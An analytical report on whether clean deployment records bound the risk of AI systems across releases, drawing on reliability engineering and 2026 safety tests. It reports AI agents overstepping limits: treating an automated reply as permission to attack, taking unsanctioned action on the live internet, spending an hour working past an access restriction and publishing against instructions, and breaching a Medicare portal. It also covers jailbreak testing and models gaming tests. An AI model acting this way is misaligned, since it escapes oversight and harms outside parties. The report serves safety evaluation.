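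The absence of a human supervisor also mattered. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. A supervisor could have refused, but Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a supervisor who only answered such requests would have had less effect on them.

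Safeguards can also lower measured failure rates, but how much depends on the model. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra in simulated office work with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A developer who assumed that Astra would benefit as much as Sol would have greatly overestimated the policy's effect. Protections against jailbreaks have also improved over several generations. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

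AISI's other main result of 2026 was accidental, and came from a July test of seven models on two simulated networks, one existing and one new. According to AISI, the test comprised 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers traced all of them to a few connected behaviours, so it is safer to count runs than actions. The rate of runs with unsanctioned action was 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

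Even that interval is for seven models pooled together. Five of them took no such action, but if AISI divided the runs equally, each model had only about 17, and 17 runs without such an action leave an upper bound of 16% on its rate.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had disabled the filters against cyberattacks. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but, OpenAI notes, didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising given this setup, and pointed out that the agents didn't need to escape from anything.

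AISI was comparing an old network with a new one, not testing the effect of internet access or filters. The 8.2% therefore shows that the hazard was substantial in this mode, but not how much each condition added to it. An agent with no connection can't reach outsiders unless it escapes, so the connection must account for some of the risk. It is unknown how much the filters would have reduced that risk.

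A longer working time can also change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods and released to a limited group inside the company. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way past a restriction on outside access, then published its results despite instructions to share them only within the company.

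Greater persistence can raise the hazard even if a model's intentions stay the same. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a model that gives up after one attempt will almost never get past it, while one that makes 500 attempts will do so about 39% of the time. The older models' clean record would then have been partly due to their giving up early.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session rather than single actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention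 over the next several weeks. This suggests an improvement, but the replay covered the kinds of failure the safeguards were built to catch, and OpenAI gives no rates or number of sessions. The company had also changed the model and its working time together, so the account doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Wider access

To measure the effect of wider access, a developer would have to keep the system the same and compare its failure rates among existing and new users. OpenAI's simulation of employees' tasks covers only existing users. OpenAI says the results are more useful as a signal about internal risk than as a measure of safety outside the company, because employees and outside users use the model differently.

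Reports of actual misuse usually describe individual cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises several that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, including a criminal who used Claude for data theft and extortion and another who used it to build ransomware for sale. These cases show that some members of the public make such requests, but not how common those people are. Ten cases among a million users and 100 among ten million would be the same rate, and a developer that looks harder will find more cases even if misuse hasn't increased.

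The argument that wider access raises the hazard therefore still rests on the weighted average, not on a measured rise. It remains a serious argument because replacing Sol with Astra could lower the hazard inside the company and raise it outside, if fewer than 1 in 320 of the employees' tasks resemble AISI's scenarios and more than 1 in 320 of the public's do.

### Systems that learn while in use

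Every comparison so far has involved versions that stay fixed during testing and use. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) discusses models that would keep adjusting their weights as they served users, which is called *continual learning*. Looking up a document or recalling an earlier chat is different because it leaves the weights unchanged. According to the article, continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale as of January 2026.

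A coding assistant of this kind might learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason. It would then refuse less and less, even though nobody had attacked it or decided to change it. Testing it more often might not solve the problem, because it could learn from the tests how to pass them.

A system that updates after each session never has a fixed hazard for a record to measure. If every update counts as a regime change, its count of clean sessions never gets past one. Oxford Martin AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that testers examined. Limiting how fast the hazard itself can rise would preserve part of the record's value. Suppose the system handles 1,000 sessions a day and its hazard can rise by at most 5% a day. Yesterday's hazard was at least 1/1.05 of today's, the day before's at least 1/1.05², and so on. Over 100 clean days, these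 fractions add up to about 21, so the record is equivalent to about 21 clean days at today's hazard. The 95% upper bound on today's hazard is about 1 in 7,000 per session, compared with 1 in 33,000 for a fixed system. A longer record would hardly help, because the sum can never exceed 21.

The 5% is hard to enforce. A developer can measure how far the weights have moved, or how the answers to a fixed set of prompts have changed, but neither measurement puts an upper bound on how much more often a rare failure that the prompts don't cover could occur.

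### How often a release is worse than the last

The belief that a change will leave the hazard no higher needs to rest on a base rate, the share of comparable past changes that did the same. Published system cards seem like the natural place to find this rate, since they usually compare the new model with its predecessor.

The cards don't form a consistent series, however. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because policies, graders and test sets change. It also retires tests that have become too easy for recent models. Each card still allows one comparison on its own tests, but an assessor has to decide what counts as worse. In the simulation of employees' tasks, Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder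 to monitor. An assessor could reasonably record the release as an improvement, or as a regression if the main concern is stolen credentials.

Running many tests on one release also does not make up for a shortage of releases. The six comparisons in the table all concern the same change of model, so they count as one ambiguous observation. METR found cheating more often in Claude Opus 4.6 than in Opus 4.5, which is another possible regression, with the differences in setup already described. Reported regressions are also a poor sample, because a surprising deterioration attracts more attention than an uneventful update.

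Even if a developer had a consistent series of ten releases, none worse than the one before, the share of harmless releases could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the share is above 80%, the level above which the belief began to help in the earlier example, would take 14 releases without a regression, or 22 with one.

A developer could make the weaker assumption that a change raises the hazard by no more than some factor, such as the ten used in the earlier example. For a new model, AISI's attack test gives little support for a tenfold limit, since the true rise from Sol to Astra could have been fifteenfold if there were 48 runs of each. Several other tests found large reductions, so the evidence does not show that new models generally raise or lower the hazard. For a new deployment mode, one change of instructions altered Astra's rate by a factor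 of about 30, and by at least seven after allowing for chance. Removing such an instruction could therefore raise the rate more than tenfold. For wider access, there is no measured factor here, but a developer can calculate one from the new mix of requests if the model and its safeguards stay the same. For a system that learns in use, the assumed factor has to grow with every update, until the old record no longer supports a useful bound.

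## Whether enough trustworthy exposure can be collected before the next change

When nobody can put a defensible limit on how much a change has raised the hazard, the developer has to start counting exposure again from zero and finish before the next change. That can work if the new system collects a lot of exposure quickly, its sessions are independent enough to count separately, and somebody notices when one goes wrong.

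### The limit that aircraft engineers reached

Some equipment in civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing such a requirement would take. Their example is a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000, but the systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. A failure-free record long enough for a 95% bound would take three times as long as these averages.

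Butler and Finelli also examined whether the trend in a program's failure rate, which usually falls each time a developer fixes a bug, could replace the tests. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

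Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that seldom act. A flight-control program receives about ten inputs a second, so it has 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission. A system that receives one input a month has hardly any. If each test of such a system took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target would fall to 16 days. They didn't expect this to help much in practice, because systems with infrequent inputs tend to do more work per input and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

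Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a parallel argument that also covered other evidence, such as backup components and good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence could support only a limited claim, and even combined they often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Regulators could then accept limited confidence, refuse the system, or set a looser requirement for its first years and openly treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

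In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier argument but objected to how people had quoted it. Readers had credited them with a fixed limit, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and what they know about similar systems. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests practical, which shifted the main doubt from the number of tests to whether the simulator and the oracle could be trusted.

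Some engineers had also used the argument to defend the existing rules. They reasoned that if nobody could demonstrate such a low failure rate, regulators were right to certify without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed. They thought that if the evidence justifies only a little confidence before a system enters service, the public is better off knowing that.

### What seven weeks of use can show

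An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, but AI models are replaced much faster. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many measures of language models' abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

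That is only a rough guide to how long a developer has. The developer may have longer, because the index covers every company's models and a model can remain in service after it loses the lead. But the seven-week figure excludes the changes to instructions, tools, filters and access that a developer makes between models, any of which may require a new count.

A popular product can make up for some of the lost time with volume. If it handles a billion sessions a week, it will complete ten million in under two hours. If all ten million finish without failure, the 95% upper bound on the hazard is 3 in 10 million per session, which still allows for up to 300 failures a week.

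The developer could go on counting until the next model arrives. Seven clean weeks would supply seven billion sessions and lower the bound to 3 in 7 billion, which permits about 22 failures a year. A more popular product would get no further. With V sessions a week and T clean weeks, the bound per session is 3/(VT). Multiplying by V gives the permitted number of failures per week:

3/(VT) × V = 3/T.

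Session volume, V, cancels out because ten times as many sessions provide ten times as much evidence but also ten times as many chances to fail. For a harm counted once for the whole world, such as an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals, only the number of weeks that pass without one matters. Seven such weeks rule out rates above about 22 a year. Ruling out a rate of one a year would take three years without such a harm, and ruling out one a century would take 300 years.

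Tests before release avoid this problem, because a simulated session adds evidence without adding risk. They can also exploit Butler and Finelli's exception, since some dangerous requests are rare in use but quick to simulate. Suppose people ask a model for help with a certain kind of weapon 100 times a week, or 5,200 times a year. To support a claim of less than one harmful answer a year, the developer has to show that the hazard on these requests is below 1 in 5,200. That takes about 15,600 requests without a harmful answer, which might take a day to simulate but would take three years to collect in live use. But the tests have to resemble what real people would ask, and somebody has to judge the answers correctly.

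Judging test sessions often takes longer than running them. If a reviewer needs two minutes per session, the 2,995 sessions needed to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 take about 100 hours to review. A claim of 1 in a million takes 100,000 hours, or roughly 400 people reviewing full-time for seven weeks. A developer who wants the stronger claim therefore needs software to do most of the judging, and the claim then depends on how many failures that software misses.

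### When ten million sessions count as a thousand

These figures treat every session as an independent trial. Suppose the ten million clean sessions came from 1,000 companies, each sending its requests through its own fixed set of instructions and documents. If each setup makes the model fail in either all of a company's sessions or none of them, the developer has run only 1,000 trials. The defensible bound is then 3 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times weaker.

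Milder dependence also weakens the bound substantially. If each company contributes 10,000 sessions and the correlation between sessions from the same company is only 0.01, the usual correction reduces ten million sessions to the equivalent of about 99,000 independent ones. The bound becomes roughly 1 in 33,000.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which failures can come in runs. Let q be the hazard and c the chance that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. The probability of n clean demands is

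(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − c)q/(1 − q)]^(n − 1).

When c equals q, a failure has no effect on the next demand, and the formula reduces to (1 − q)^n. As c rises, the same number of failures is packed into fewer, longer runs, so a test is more likely to miss them all. For a hazard of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of 2,995 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence |
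|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 5% | 2,995 |
| 50% | 22% | about 6,000 |
| 90% | 74% | about 30,000 |
| 99% | 97% | about 300,000 |
| 100% | 99.9% | no number is enough |

Failures can come in runs for several reasons. A system's inputs may drift into a region where it fails and stay there for a while, or one failure may corrupt the system's memory and cause others. Zhao adds that, for language models, separate requests may share a user, a retrieved document or a server, and that an early answer affects the questions that follow it. A published jailbreak also causes runs of failures, across many users. The model may handle a billion sessions safely before anyone discovers the jailbreak, then fail thousands of times in a day.

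*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that, in some cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a clean one. In a simplified example, an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails independently on 1 in 10,000 demands. The only alternative is that the system fails on every demand if a hidden condition is present, which has a probability of 1 in 100, and never fails otherwise. After 10,000 clean demands, the assessor's confidence in the first possibility drops to 77%, because the second would nearly always produce a clean record. A single isolated failure would have ruled out the second possibility.

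But Salako and Zhao also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim. They advise assessors to check before they begin whether they are confident enough in the system for testing to help, because otherwise even a long run without failures will eventually lower their confidence.

Zhao recommends that developers record where each conversation starts and ends, when the system resets, and, as far as privacy allows, which sessions share a user or a source of documents. Analysts can then better estimate how much independent evidence there is, though they can't measure how failures cluster from a record that contains none.

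### Whose hazard the record bounds

Two people can run the same program and encounter its faults at very different rates. Zhao therefore argues that reliability is a property of a system as particular people use it, and illustrates this with Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults Adams counted would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. But for a user whose work triggered one of the rare faults every day, removing that fault would matter more.

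A bound for all users together can hide a much higher hazard for one user. Suppose a hospital contributes 1,000 of the ten million clean sessions. The overall hazard may be as high as 3 in 10 million, and all of the failures could occur in the hospital's sessions, which would make its own hazard 3 in 1,000. The hospital's 1,000 clean sessions alone give the same bound. The other 9,999,000 sessions don't lower it unless somebody can argue that the hospital's use of the model resembles that of the other users.

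Zhao suggests statistical methods that supplement the evidence for small groups with some evidence from other groups, while allowing for differences between them. This reduces the exposure each group needs, but it again requires an assumption about how the groups are related. Zhao also proposes that developers run fuller test campaigns after major changes, with light monitoring and periodic updates in between. Frequent releases would then take less work to assess, though someone would have to decide which changes are minor.

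Agents produce fewer trials than chatbots. Zhao notes that the natural unit for agents may be a complete mission, but leaves a full method for them to later research. If a mission lasts a day, 1,000 copies running for seven weeks complete 49,000 missions. A clean record over those missions puts an upper bound on the hazard of about 1 in 16,000 per mission, but only if the copies don't share memory or influence one another.

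### Failures that surface late

A record can be clean because nothing failed or because nobody noticed the failures. As with a test oracle that misses failures, each session counts as only d of a session, where d is the probability that a failure is detected. If a developer accurately judges a random 1% of sessions and learns nothing about the rest, ten million sessions with no detected failures count as 100,000. If d might be zero for some type of failure, the record sets no upper bound on how often that type occurs.

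Detection can also come too late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence that patient records had been accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

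Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. By OpenAI's account, which the post relays, staff found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work after a separate incident in July. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Anthropic had a similar delay. Anadolu Agency reported that at the end of July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The date of disclosure doesn't show when the company first knew.

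Anyone checking OpenAI's record on 6 August, seven weeks after the access, would have counted 18 June as a clean day. OpenAI found the breach because another incident gave it a reason to search. Detection may therefore be least likely in quiet periods, the same periods that produce clean records.

A developer can correct for delay by weighting each past week by the probability that a failure in that week would have surfaced by now. Suppose every failure eventually surfaces, and the delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of eight weeks. Seven weeks without an observed failure then count as only 2.3 weeks, and the upper bound on the rate of a worldwide harm rises from 22 a year to about 67. If only half of all failures ever surface, with the same delays, the bound rises to about 134. If every failure takes exactly eight weeks to surface, the seven weeks provide no evidence.

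Waiting makes old weeks more trustworthy. After another 16 weeks without bad news, the original seven weeks would count as about 6.4. But at one change every seven weeks, the system would have changed at least twice by then.

Failures can also become harder to notice as models improve. Zhou and colleagues, whose study Zhao cites, found that models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than earlier ones but also more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People overlooked some of these errors, especially on difficult questions. Using several judges solves the problem only if they miss different errors, so developers also need a set of cases whose correct verdicts they already know.

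### What public incident counts miss

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's logs, so they often rely on public reports of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such reports track what happens. It compares the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents mainly from the media, with company reports on self-driving cars in California. Companies testing these cars there must report any collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

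The two records agreed only weakly. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.12, rising to only 0.20 when the researchers allowed for a two-month delay. The researchers also used each record separately to sort the months into six phases, such as rare or rapidly growing. The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

The public database contained no incident in 54% of months, although Abraham and colleagues state that companies reported at least one collision every month. (They also give the monthly range as 0 to 22, so one of the two statements must be wrong.) Across the longer period they studied, incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database. Newspapers have little reason to cover minor collisions, so the database probably includes more serious accidents more often and sooner than these figures suggest.

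Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of publicly reported self-driving car incidents stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the trend could have been due to chance. Without mileage data, nobody could have distinguished safer cars from less driving. Abraham and colleagues know of no other area of AI with both mandatory incident reports and a public measure of use. A month without news of incidents is therefore very weak evidence that a language model caused none.

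### Testing where failures are likely

Testers don't have to sample at random. If failures are concentrated in a few kinds of input, testers can focus on those and correct for the skewed sample when they estimate the overall hazard. Suppose 1 in 1,000 maths questions contains the fraction 2/7, and a model gets 1% of those wrong but never fails on the others. Its overall hazard is 1 in 100,000, so random testing finds about one failure per 100,000 questions. A tester who asks only questions containing 2/7 finds about one failure per 100, and can recover the overall hazard by counting each failure as a thousandth of one.

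Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate to within about 10% would ordinarily take ten million tests. Their method starts with random questions, identifies features the failures share, and draws more questions with those features in the next round. After several rounds, it estimates the overall failure rate, giving less weight to the kinds of question it has oversampled.

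In tests on school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, failures were highly concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling. It also separated models that ordinary scores could not, such as two that were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same problem but had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

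These savings depend on finding failures. If a round produces none, the method has no basis for changing its mix of questions, so the next round uses the same mix. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that had too few failures to measure. A developer with a clean record also has too few failures, and so starts with no advantage over random testing. The previous model's failures could suggest where to look, but most of the saving disappears if the new model fails on different inputs.

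The experiments also had advantages that testing a public chatbot lacks. Each problem had about 100,000 versions, the researchers knew all of them, and every question had one right answer. The researchers chose how often each version should appear, whereas a chatbot's developer has to estimate what users will ask. Weighting can't make up for inputs that nobody tested, and attackers will look for those inputs.

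Even cutting the required testing by a factor of 156 would leave the strictest claims out of reach, since Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years would still be about 7,300. A claim of 1 in a billion per session would need 19 million clean tests instead of three billion. A computer might be able to run that many, but the lower figure holds only if the reduction found in school maths carries over to harms that are much harder to list and to judge.

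### Which harms fit between two releases

Whether a seven-week interval is long enough depends on what counts as one trial and how soon a failure becomes visible. The figures below are for 95% confidence with no failures.

| Claim | One trial | Clean trials needed | Possible in seven weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies are abusive | A judged session | 2,995 | Yes |
| Less than one harmful answer a year to a known request that people make 100 times a week | A simulated request | About 15,600 | Yes, if the tests match real requests |
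| Fewer than 1 in a million sessions leak a password | A session checked by software | About 3 million | Yes, if sessions are independent and the software misses few leaks |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 customers have a setup that makes the model fail | A customer | 2,995 | Only with thousands of customers |
| Less than one intrusion a year that takes eight weeks to discover | A week old enough for discovery | About 156 | No |
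| Less than one worldwide catastrophe a year | A week | About 156 | No |

Testers can certify a model against some severe harms before its next change. If a harm requires the model to answer a particular kind of request, they can make such requests thousands of times in a laboratory and judge the answers the same day.

It is much harder to collect enough evidence about harms that depend on circumstances nobody can reproduce. A model that would sabotage its developer only after months of undisturbed access may behave well in every short test, and a flaw shared by all copies may stay hidden until one event triggers it everywhere. Seven weeks is too short to rule out such harms, however many people use the system.
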